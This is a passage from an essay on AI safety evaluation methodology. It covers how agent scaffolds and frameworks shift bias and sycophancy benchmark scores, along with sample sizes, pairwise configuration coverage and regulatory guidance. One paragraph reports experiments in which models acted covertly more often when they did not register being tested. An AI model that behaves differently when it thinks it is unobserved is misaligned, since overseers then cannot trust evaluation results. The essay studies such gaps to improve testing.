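Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus 4.6's results. The loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. Opus 4.6's scores therefore don't explain the main finding. But the other five models were still tested with software that Opus 4.6 helped build, so this analysis can't rule out a bias in the software.

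Gringras also argues that a builder's advantage should have helped Opus 4.6 about equally in every configuration, whereas it had the largest loss of any model under map-reduce. This is somewhat reassuring, but an advantage confined to direct calls would produce the same pattern. It would inflate the starting score of Opus 4.6 and make its loss under map-reduce look larger than it was. Gringras has published the code and calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

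### Models left out and models replaced

Gringras tested only large general-purpose chat models. The study left out small models, open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, specialised reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, and models fine-tuned for a field such as medicine. Many companies use such models because they are cheaper or can run on the company's own computers.

Much of the evidence on refusals and retrieval comes from small open models, so it has the opposite gap. Combining it with Gringras's results requires assuming either that scaffolds affect small models as they affect large ones, or that retrieval affects large models as it affects small ones. The differences between small and large Gemma models with access to Wikipedia suggest that neither assumption is safe.

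Results also age quickly. Gringras used the versions available in February 2026. By May, the leading models included GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the test.

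The median paper was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 analyzed papers that stated a date.

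Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish two reasons for a gap between the models a paper tests and the best ones available. The paper can test an old model or a weaker member of a current family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Both affect what readers can conclude, yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class instead of the models tested.

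A simpler measure, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it, shows the same trend in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026.

An old result may still hold. These measures track general ability, and a newer model could have the same weakness under map-reduce as an older one. It might also write better sub-questions and lose far less, and the only way to find out is to run a new test.

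### Testing only the model in use

Most of these worries matter less to a company that only needs to know how its own system behaves. If it plans to run GPT-5.2 in a map-reduce system, it can test that system directly, without knowing how map-reduce affects models in general. For this purpose, six models are six separate tests, and an interval based on resampling items is appropriate as long as it is calculated for that one model. Gringras takes a similar view and recommends testing each combination of model, prompt and scaffold.

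The reply doesn't help people who have to decide before they know which model will be used. A government agency writing a testing standard has to cover models that don't exist yet. A scaffold developer may let customers choose any model and switch whenever a cheaper one appears. These people need either evidence from many model families or an explanation of the effect, such as lost answer options, that they can check in each new model.

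Even if a company tests only one model, such as GPT-5.2, the score may be misleading if the same model family also writes the items and judges the answers. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the company has to record which version the provider served and repeat the test when that version changes.

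## Small checks of whether results hold in real use

Repeating a full study in realistic software is slow and expensive, so a tester may repeat only a small part of it. Gringras did this with 50 items per configuration in three software packages that developers use to build AI agents. Gringras found some large losses, but the check was too small to show whether the smaller differences were real or negligible.

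### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is how well a test result holds in real use. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), citing the psychologist Egon Brunswik's 1956 work, defines it more narrowly as how closely a benchmark's tasks resemble real work. Resemblance makes a result more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it. A lifelike simulation could give the wrong answer because its simulated customers are more patient than real ones, and an artificial test could predict real customers' complaints quite well.

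Ecological validity is easy to confuse with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, first examines whether models have a single tendency to decline harmful requests, since no test can measure a trait that doesn't exist. Both kinds of validity differ from statistical precision, which is how little a score would change with other items of the same kind.

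Suppose a library tests its chatbot's model for age bias with 500 BBQ items, using direct calls, and the model scores 90%:

| Question | Property | A way it could fail | Would more items help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the items measure age bias? | Construct validity | The model loses points for caution, not prejudice | No |
| Would the chatbot do as well with its own prompts, documents and readers? | Ecological validity | The chatbot retrieves a document that contains a stereotype | No |
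| Would 500 other BBQ items give a similar score? | Precision | The sample happened to contain easy items | Yes |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider pool of similar questions. The library needs to know how well the chatbot does on questions from its own readers, and neither quantity measures that.

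Giving a model tools and long tasks doesn't guarantee that a test's results will hold in real use. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the simulated users, permissions and policies in well-known agent benchmarks may not match those of a particular product, so testers have to establish ecological validity. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), small changes to the prompt, scaffold or token budget can reverse a reported result.

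A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. A recognisable test could therefore make a model seem safer than it would be in use.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results generalise from test conditions to the real world.

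### Fifty items in three agent frameworks

The three packages that Gringras tried were LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Such packages, known as agent frameworks, provide ready-made code for arranging model calls, passing work between agents and connecting tools. The table shows the results on BBQ:

| Configuration | Compared with | Change in points | Net change in items |
|---|---|---|---|
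| LangChain, chain with bias review | Direct call | −24 | −12 |
| LangChain, map-reduce | Direct call | −4 | −2 |
| The study's own map-reduce | Direct call | −28 | −14 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff between agents | Direct call | −6 | −3 |
| CrewAI, three agents | CrewAI, two agents | +12 | +6 |

A tester can judge such changes by looking only at the items whose results changed. If a scaffold made no real difference, each of those items would be as likely to get worse as to get better. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If all *k* changed items got worse, the p-value is 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is 0.25 for three items, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six.

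A net change of fewer than six items therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level, whichever items changed. The changes under LangChain's map-reduce and the OpenAI handoff were smaller than that, so neither is significant. The two large losses would be significant even if six items had improved in each case. The p-value would be 0.02 for the bias review, with 18 items worse, and 0.009 for the study's own map-reduce, with 20 worse.

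The 4-point loss doesn't show that LangChain's map-reduce is harmless. If five items got worse and three got better, the 95% interval would run from about −15 to +7 points, which includes a serious loss but not one of 28 points. The study's own version ran on the same 50 items with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so the comparison is decent evidence that a map-reduce design doesn't have to lose 28 points. In the LangChain version, the workers could see the original question.

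The bias-review result also agrees with a larger experiment in the main study, where insistent instructions to look for bias lowered every model's BBQ score. The effect does not seem to depend on the scaffold code written for the study.

None of this tests a deployed product, although Gringras calls the packages "production frameworks". A framework supplies components, and the company that uses it writes the prompts, connects its own documents and tools, adds filters and decides what happens when a call fails. Two companies could build their assistants with LangChain and end up with very different systems. Running benchmark items through the frameworks brought the code that arranges the calls closer to practice, but the questions, the users and most of the surrounding system remained as artificial as before. Gringras lists larger tests in production environments as future work.

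### Is the CrewAI gain real?

Unlike the other tests, Gringras's CrewAI test compared one multi-agent system with another. The two-agent system got 42 of 50 items right, and the three-agent system got 48. These scores don't show whether either system is safer than a direct call.

It is also unclear whether the 12-point gain is more than chance. The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. It is known as a Wald interval:

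12 ± 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04/50 + 0.84 × 0.16/50) × 100 = 12 ± 11.5

The resulting interval, +0.5 to +23.5 points, just excludes zero. Newcombe's method, which works better for small samples and for scores near 100%, gives −0.2 to +24.8, which just includes zero. The conclusion is not firm because it depends on which of these two standard formulas is used.

Both systems answered the same items, so a paired test is more appropriate. The three-agent system got only two items wrong, which means that at most two items can have gone from right to wrong. That leaves three possibilities:

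| Items that improved | Items that got worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

Gringras's paper gives the two totals but not this split, so readers can't tell which row applies. It reports that the third agent, an adjudicator, reversed 26 of the 29 wrong changes that a bias-checking agent had made to answers. Those reversals happened between two steps of the three-agent system, so they don't show on how many items the two systems differed. Gringras also warns that they may not explain the gain.

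On the full set of 150 items, the three-agent system scored 88.7% and the two-agent system 80.7%. Even this larger sample doesn't settle whether the three-agent system is better. The Wald interval for the 8-point difference is −0.1 to +16.1, and the paired p-value could be anywhere between 0.0005 and about 0.1, depending on how many items the two systems' results differed on. A table of results for each item would determine the p-value without further testing.

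### What 50 items can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%. Suppose a model scores 90% through direct calls, and a tester runs 50 items in each of two configurations and compares the totals. The true score would have to fall by about 23 points, to 67%, for the check to have 80% power. Gringras calculates that a fall of 5.8 points is enough with 500 items per configuration.

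A paired comparison helps, but its power is still limited with 50 pairs. In the best case, where the scaffold makes some items worse and none better, it has 80% power to detect a drop of 15 to 16 points. It would still miss a 10-point drop more than half the time.

Gringras's own work shows how far a result from 50 items can move. Before the larger experiment on insistent bias review, Gringras tried it with 50 items on three models. The table gives the change in BBQ score in each experiment:

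| Model | 50 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 | −12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −22.0 | −13.0 |

The pilot ranked the three models in roughly the right order and found that the instructions could cause large losses. But it showed a small gain for Opus 4.6 where the larger experiment found a small loss, and it put GPT-5.2's loss 9 points higher than in the larger experiment. Someone using the pilot to choose between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 would have seen a 10-point difference that almost disappeared in the larger experiment.

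Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a system gives no unsafe response to *n* items, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. For 50 items this is 5.8%, so a chatbot that passes all 50 could still give about 580 unsafe responses in a month of 10,000 similar questions. If the true rate were one in a thousand, there would be only a 5% chance of finding any unsafe responses in the 50-item check.

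The most demanding task is to show that a change of configuration makes no important difference. The whole confidence interval then has to fit inside the equivalence margin, and for a small margin the interval has to be very narrow. If the two configurations are truly equal, the number of paired items needed for 80% power is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *f* / Δ²

Here *f* is the share of items whose result changes in either direction, Δ is the margin, and the two constants come from the normal distribution. With *f* at 10% and a margin of 2 points, *n* is about 2,100. In Gringras's main study, 14.8% of paired answers changed, which raises *n* to about 3,200. If the true difference were a 1-point loss, still inside the margin, a tester would need about 6,200 items even with *f* at 10%.

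If two items in a 50-item check improve and two get worse, the two scores are identical, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points.

| Aim | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 90% to 67% | 50 per configuration |
| Detect a fall of 5.8 points from 90% | 500 per configuration |
| Rule out a failure rate above 1%, with no failures seen | 300 |
| Rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, with no failures seen | 3,000 |
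| Show equivalence within 2 points, if 10% of results change | 2,100 pairs |

All these figures assume unrelated items, so the real requirements would be higher for BBQ, where many items share a template.

### More items or more systems

A check of whether results hold in real use has two sample sizes, the number of items and the number of systems. The calculations so far are for the number of items. They suit a library testing its own chatbot, but a researcher drawing conclusions about agent software in general also needs to test enough systems, just as conclusions about language models in general require testing enough models.

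Suppose the true effect of moving from a direct call to a production system varies between systems with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *m* systems and *n* items in each, the 95% interval for the average effect extends about this far on either side:

*t* × √((10² + *v*/*n*)/*m*)

The value of *t* depends on the number of systems, and *v* is the variance of the change on a single item. If 10% of results change, *v* is about 1,000 when measured in squared points. Using separate random items for each system gives:

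| Systems | Items in each | Interval for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | ±27 points |
| 3 | Unlimited | ±25 points |
| 15 | 10 | ±8 points |
| 30 | 50 | ±4 points |

With three systems, going from 50 items each to an unlimited number barely narrows the interval, but spreading the same 150 items over 15 systems shrinks it by more than two-thirds. With only ten items per system, though, the interval for each one would be about ±20 points, which is too wide to learn almost anything about that system. Setting up 15 systems also takes far more work than running extra items in three, which may be why people running small checks usually add items first.

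The formula also assumes that the systems tested are a fair sample of those in use. Three well-known frameworks are not a fair sample, and products built on the same framework and model may share the same faults. Even with a fair sample, Gringras's check wouldn't support an average, because the CrewAI comparison measures something different from the other two.

### Statistical remedies and their limits

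According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Better methods for comparing results are available, and several require very few resources.

**Paired designs** are the cheapest improvement, since they need only the same items in both configurations and a record of each result. Miller gives a formula for planning them:

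*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / δ²

δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and *V* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1.96 and 0.84. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, which leads Miller to suggest that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

A tester who can't get more items can have the model answer each one several times. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces the randomness that comes from the model's answers but not the randomness that comes from the choice of items, so adding more answers eventually stops helping. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose, because that changes the model's behaviour and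 can make scores more variable.

**Exact and Bayesian intervals** correct a fault in the usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem and so needs a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on thousands of simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. On a real set of 20 questions about tool use, some intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width.

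The second problem arises whenever a model gets every item right, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two other methods. The Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. A Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true scores as equally likely and then updates on the results, runs from 93.0% to just under 100%. These methods show the uncertainty in a small check more accurately, but they don't make the check more informative. The Bayesian interval also depends on its starting assumption, so a tester who begins with strong confidence in a system will need more failures to change the conclusion.

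Miller's formulas are meant for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them when there are thousands, so the two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests. A 50-item check is well within the range where Bowyer and colleagues advise against the usual formula.

**Hierarchical models**, also called mixed models, analyse all the results together. They estimate how hard each item is and how able each system is, so a result on one item contributes to the estimates for others. NIST applied such models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Hierarchical models can also reveal faulty questions, but they need more assumptions about the data, only some of which the tester can check.

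A hierarchical model can also include the variation between systems, so it suits a check with two sample sizes. But three systems provide very little information about how much systems vary. The model will still produce an estimate, but that estimate will depend heavily on its assumptions, and further analysis can't replace testing more systems.

Sequential testing lets a tester start small and add items until the answer is clear. This saves money when a system fails badly, because the test can stop early. But the tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. When there is no real difference, someone who checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will still report one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. One standard correction is to require a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five checks. Tests that stop early also tend to overstate the effect,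 because they stop when the results happen to look extreme. If a system is nearly as safe as the original, showing that the two are equivalent will still take thousands of items.

### What a small check is good for

Small checks are good at finding faults in the test itself. The International Network advises testers to run part of the data first, to catch bugs and confirm that the results are in the expected range before starting the full test. Reading the raw responses exposed both programming errors in Gringras's framework check, and 50 responses are few enough for one person to read in full.

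Small checks are also good at finding large failures. A fault that affects a fifth of all answers is almost certain to appear several times in 50 items. The loss of 14 items under the study's own map-reduce was clear from just 50 items and matched the direction of the main study. One such result is enough to disprove the claim that a configuration is harmless, or to justify delaying a launch while developers look for the cause.

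A good result from a small check is much weaker evidence than a bad one. If the library's model gets 45 of 50 items right through direct calls and its finished chatbot gets 30, the library has found a serious problem for very little money. If the chatbot also gets 45, the library can rule out a large drop, but the chatbot may still score several points lower on safety than the model that the developer tested.

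## How to choose representative test configurations

Most products can run in more configurations than anyone could test thoroughly, so a tester has to choose a few. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

### Three aims

To estimate safety in typical use, a tester has to test configurations in proportion to how often people use them. To find the worst plausible configuration, the tester has to search for the lowest score among the settings that a customer or attacker could realistically use. To compare models fairly, the tester has to test them all under the same conditions, even if no product uses those conditions.

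The table applies each aim to two models, using Gringras's scores for direct calls and three default scaffolds. The typical-use row uses an invented mix of 70% direct calls, 20% ReAct and 10% map-reduce.

| Aim | Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | 83.3% | 67.6% | 15.7 |
| Worst of the four configurations | 69.7% (map-reduce) | 67.0% (direct) | 2.7 |
| Comparison under direct calls | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |

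No single configuration could have produced all three rows. Direct calls put the two models on an equal footing but miss the 15.5 points that Opus 4.6 loses under map-reduce. Testing only map-reduce would reveal that loss, but it would put Opus 4.6 almost 14 points below its typical score and miss Llama 4's lowest score, which comes from direct calls. Of the other four models, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest under map-reduce, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest under ReAct.

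The worst case depends on what the test measures. In a test of bias or refusals, it is the configuration that produces the largest number of unsafe responses. In a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, it is the configuration in which the model performs best. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore advised testers with several versions of a scaffold to use the one that performs best. A scaffold that loses half of each question could make a model seem unsafe in a bias test but safe in a hacking test, because the model would perform poorly.

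The tester also has to decide which configurations are plausible, preferably before seeing any scores. One reasonable choice is to include everything a customer can switch on, plus anything an attacker with a stated budget could add.

Searching for the lowest score tends to exaggerate how unsafe the model is. Suppose the model's true safety rate is 90% in each of twelve configurations, and a tester runs 100 separate items in each. By chance alone, the lowest of the twelve scores will average about 85%. The tester should therefore run the lowest-scoring configuration again on fresh items before reporting its score.

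### Weighting scores by use

For typical use, the tester multiplies each configuration's score by its share of use and adds the results:

typical safety = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s* is the measured safety in one configuration, *w* is that configuration's share of use, and the shares add up to 1. The next table does this for Opus 4.6 with two invented mixes, one for a product that is mostly a chatbot and one for a product that mostly splits up long tasks:

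| Configuration | Opus 4.6's score | Chat product | Task-splitting product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 85.2% | 70% | 10% |
| ReAct | 83.2% | 20% | 10% |
| Multi-agent critic | 83.9% | 0% | 20% |
| Map-reduce | 69.7% | 10% | 60% |
| **Weighted score** | | **83.3%** | **75.4%** |

The same model is about 8 points less safe in the task-splitting product. A simple average of the four configurations would give 80.5%, which is wrong for both products.

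The mix can also change which model a buyer should prefer. Applying the same weights to the sycophancy test gives these shares of answers that resist the user's opinion:

| Model | Chat product | Task-splitting product |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 45.0% |

Errors in the usage weights can affect the overall score more than sampling error does. If map-reduce made up 30% of the chat product's use instead of 10%, with fewer direct calls, the overall score for Opus 4.6 would fall by 3.1 points. Sampling error is only about ±1.5 points, because each score is based on about 2,600 items.

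The calculation assumes that people ask the same kinds of question in every configuration, which is often false. They might use direct calls for quick facts and map-reduce for long contracts. If the records show this pattern, the tester should give each combination of configuration and question type its own weight.

None of Gringras's four benchmarks is a sample of the requests that people send to a product. A company can build a more representative test by sampling its logged requests, removing personal details and sending them through the configuration under test. This brings the mix of topics and the mix of configurations close to real use at the same time, but it has weaknesses:

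- In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the old model said, so they may make no sense as replies to a new one.
- A random sample can easily miss rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of containing any. The tester can deliberately include more of the requests that look risky and then give each of them less weight when estimating typical use.
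- The logs describe the people who used the old product, who may differ from the users of a new one.

### From a safety claim to a list of conditions

The first step is to write down the claim that the test should support. For example, "the library's chatbot is unbiased" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, in the settings the library's website uses, fewer than 2% of the chatbot's answers to readers' questions about other people rely on a stereotype. This version specifies the behaviour, the users, the configuration and an acceptable failure rate.

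The tester then lists the conditions that differ between the available tests and real use. Suppose the library's system has the following options:

- two response formats: choosing from a menu and writing freely
- four scaffolds: direct calls, ReAct, a critic and map-reduce
- three levels of tool access: none, tools that only read records, and tools that can also change them
- three retrieval conditions: none, the library's own documents, and web pages
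- three system prompts: none, the standard one, and one for the children's section

The weights come from usage records, which should show which components ran, since a component that is only available may have little effect. In Gringras's ReAct runs, for example, the models used a tool only about a quarter of the time. A new product has no records, but the library could run a trial with staff or use figures from a similar service. It could also calculate the score under several plausible mixes. If the claim holds under all of them, the exact weights don't matter much.

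Frequency alone is a poor guide to which configurations to test. The children's prompt might account for 1% of requests, and tools that can change records for even less. A serious fault in either would barely change the weighted average, so the tester should put them on a separate list of high-risk configurations, each with its own result.

### Checking what reaches each model call

Before a large test, the tester should log the full input to every model call in a few dozen runs and check which parts of the request arrive. If a call never receives a crucial document, the developer can fix that before anyone pays to measure the consequences.

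Testers need to trace more than one kind of content. In Gringras's map-reduce runs, the answer options almost never reached the workers, but all 423 worker inputs contained at least one key term from the system prompt. In a pilot with the Recursive Language Model scaffold, between 78% and 88% of sub-calls contained the options, but none contained the original system prompt. A tester who traced only the options would have flagged map-reduce and approved a scaffold that dropped the safety instructions.

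A trace shows that an instruction reached the model, but not that the model followed it. To check that, the tester can add a harmless instruction with a visible effect, such as ending each answer with a particular word, and count how often the word appears. The tester should add this instruction only in the trace runs, because it could change the model's behaviour.

### Covering 216 configurations with twelve

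The library's five conditions can combine in 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 ways. Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, uses a much smaller set in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. There are 89 such pairs here, including "map-reduce with web pages" and "children's prompt with no tools". The following twelve configurations cover them all:

| | Scaffold | Format | Tools | Retrieval | System prompt |
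|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct | Menu | None | None | None |
| 2 | Direct | Free text | Read | Library | Standard |
| 3 | Direct | Menu | Change | Web | Children's |
| 4 | ReAct | Free text | None | Library | Children's |
| 5 | ReAct | Menu | Read | Web | None |
| 6 | ReAct | Free text | Change | None | Standard |
| 7 | Critic | Menu | None | Web | Standard |
| 8 | Critic | Free text | Read | None | Children's |
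| 9 | Critic | Menu | Change | Library | None |
| 10 | Map-reduce | Free text | None | None | Standard |
| 11 | Map-reduce | Menu | Read | Library | Children's |
| 12 | Map-reduce | Free text | Change | Web | None |

The minimum is twelve configurations, because the four scaffolds and three levels of tool access form twelve pairs and each configuration contains only one.

A pairwise design can miss failures that occur only when three particular settings are combined. The five conditions form 261 combinations of three settings, and twelve configurations can cover at most 120 of them. The table never combines map-reduce, library documents and tools that can change records. Suppose a worker reads a document about overdue books without seeing the reader's question, and then uses a tool to suspend the reader's account. That failure depends on all three settings, so none of the twelve tests would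 reveal it. If the tester can foresee such a danger, the combination belongs on the high-risk list.

A low score on one configuration, such as configuration 12, could come from any of its five settings or a combination of them. The tester can investigate by resetting one setting at a time to its baseline level, which takes at most five more configurations.

The method suits ordinary software better than language models, because many software bugs appear every time certain settings are combined. A model might behave unsafely in only 3% of responses under a given pair of settings, so a small test of that pair could easily miss the problem. The average of the twelve scores also doesn't estimate typical safety, because the design gives rare and common settings similar weight.

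Some combinations may not exist in the product. If the menu version never has tools that can change records, the tester has to replace configurations 3 and 9 and make sure their other pairs still appear in the test set.

### Screening and confirming

The twelve configurations are a screen, a cheap first round that looks for large problems. A second round then measures a few configurations precisely. It should include:

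- a common baseline, such as direct calls with a published prompt, for comparison with other models
- the most frequent configurations
- the high-risk configurations
- the configuration with the lowest score in the screen

With 100 items in each of the twelve configurations and 1,000 in each of five chosen for confirmation, the library would score 6,200 responses. Running 1,000 items in all 216 configurations would produce 216,000 responses to score. The number of items needed depends on how small a difference matters, and showing that two configurations are equivalent within 2 points can take several thousand.

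The confirmation round needs new items, because items already used to adjust prompts or choose configurations can no longer give an unbiased result. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests exploring with two to five items, using 70% to 80% of the data for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. With that split, keeping 1,000 items for confirmation would require at least 3,300 in total. But the network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more, so a tester with few items can reasonably keep a larger share for the final test.

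### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure, mostly for capability tests. NIST's draft guide on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, was open for comment until 31 March 2026, and the International Network's guidance of July 2026 still refers to that draft. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University pointed out that the draft concentrates on model capabilities, and asked for a wider scope. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also asks NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate kind of evaluation.

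Following the NIST draft, the International Network names three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. The network's advice on comparability is useful when these conflict. Testers should always score outputs the same way, but whether they should also standardise prompts and settings depends on the aim. A model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. The network also recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

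However, the network's document excludes tests of refusal, of agents and of how a model tends to behave, which together cover much of what safety benchmarks measure. The network does say that many of its practices also apply to agents.

Such details had already mattered in the joint maths exercise of late 2024, when some of the network's members got different scores. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the exercise's first finding was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The later joint test of data leaks by the Singaporean and Korean institutes suggests that partners also need to agree on simulated users, tools and exclusion rules.

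The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, deals more directly with the choice of configuration. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to tests that match the methods relevant attackers could use to draw out a model's abilities, which serves the worst-case aim. The tests must also match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools, which is closer to the typical-use aim.

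The expected context includes products that the developer plans and, in some cases, products that others have built on similar models. A developer that sells only a chatbot must still consider agents if it knows that customers turn such models into agents. The code also counts several versions as part of "the model", including the most advanced ones, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and any widely used ones.

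Signatories can support a claim of external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This shows the gap between test and use but doesn't close it. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter specifies the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and lists discriminatory bias only as a possible source of risk.

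NIST has since moved towards customised testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, AI 200-2, which NIST opened for comment until 6 October. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This suits a library that wants to test its own chatbot, but results from customised tests are harder to compare.

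### What developers disclose

Developers seem to pay more attention to configuration when they test for dangerous abilities. Gringras notes that Anthropic, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted scaffolds for those tests but not for the bias and truthfulness scores in model cards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their methods with the requirements of the European code. It records that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in some weapons tests, results based on five attempts. Such details help readers judge whether a developer tried hard enough to find the worst case. To judge typical use, readers would also need to know the product's system prompt, tools, filters and retrieval.

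In an early 2026 blog post, Gringras wrote that no major model card they had reviewed gave the response format of its safety benchmarks or scores in both formats.

### Gringras's proposals

Gringras recommends several changes to safety testing, which vary in how well the evidence supports them.

A paired-format rule would require developers to report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Gringras rates the cost as low and calls a score in one format "uninterpretable". There is a strong case for the rule when users encounter the behaviour as free text, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 swapped places on sycophancy when the format changed. But "uninterpretable" is too strong, since multiple-choice scores are enough for some purposes, such as checking a new version of a model for changes. A universal rule would also make some testers pay for open-ended grading they don't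 need. Requiring testers to state the format would cost almost nothing, and they could run a sample of items in both formats whenever the product's format differs from the test's.

One possible rule is that developers must test any model intended for use as an agent both with direct calls and with at least one scaffold that breaks up the task, such as map-reduce. This would have exposed the largest losses in Gringras's study. But the result depends heavily on the implementation. Models lost far fewer points with LangChain's version of map-reduce than with Gringras's, so a developer could satisfy the rule by choosing a version that lowers scores less. The rule would also have missed Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score, which came under ReAct. It makes sense as a stress test, but testing the scaffold that customers will use is more informative.

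In **propagation checks**, auditors would measure how many safety-critical instructions reach the final model calls. This proposal is probably the most useful for the effort, because it takes a few dozen runs, works on real products and can show directly what to fix. Gringras's main evidence concerns the loss of answer options, but free-text products have no answer options, so auditors need to decide what information matters in each product.

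One option is for model cards to show a table of safety scores by benchmark and configuration, with no overall score. The main advantage is that readers can apply their own weights. A buyer could see that Opus 4.6 resists sycophancy better than GPT-5.2 in a chat product and worse in a task-splitting one, which a single score would hide. The reliability of combined scores is also doubtful, which is another reason to publish the individual scores.

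A matrix can also mislead by hiding uncertainty. In Gringras's colour scheme, a cell is green if the estimated loss is no more than 2 points, however uncertain the estimate. An estimated loss of 1 point with an interval from a loss of 8 to a gain of 6 would therefore look safe. Each cell should show its interval and the number of items, and cells for untested configurations should be left blank.

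The **number needed to harm**, a measure borrowed from medicine, is the average number of requests it takes to produce one more unsafe response than direct calls would. It equals 1 divided by the loss in safety, so for Opus 4.6 under map-reduce it is 1/0.155, or about 6. Most people will find this easier to grasp than percentage points, but it is unstable for small effects. For ReAct, Gringras gives 133, but the interval for the underlying loss is 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, which corresponds to anything from 83 to 500. The measure has no meaning where a scaffold improves safety. It also describes failures on benchmark items, which may be much harder or easier than ordinary requests.

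A **methodology stamp** on each scorecard would record whether the testers registered their plan in advance, hid the model's identity from the scorer, checked the scores with a second method and repeated the analysis under different assumptions. This information would help readers, but they can easily read more quality into a stamp than it guarantees. For example, repeating the analysis did not reveal the scoring error with the pronoun "I". The stamp should also record whether anyone read a sample of the raw responses.

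### Objections to testing realistic configurations

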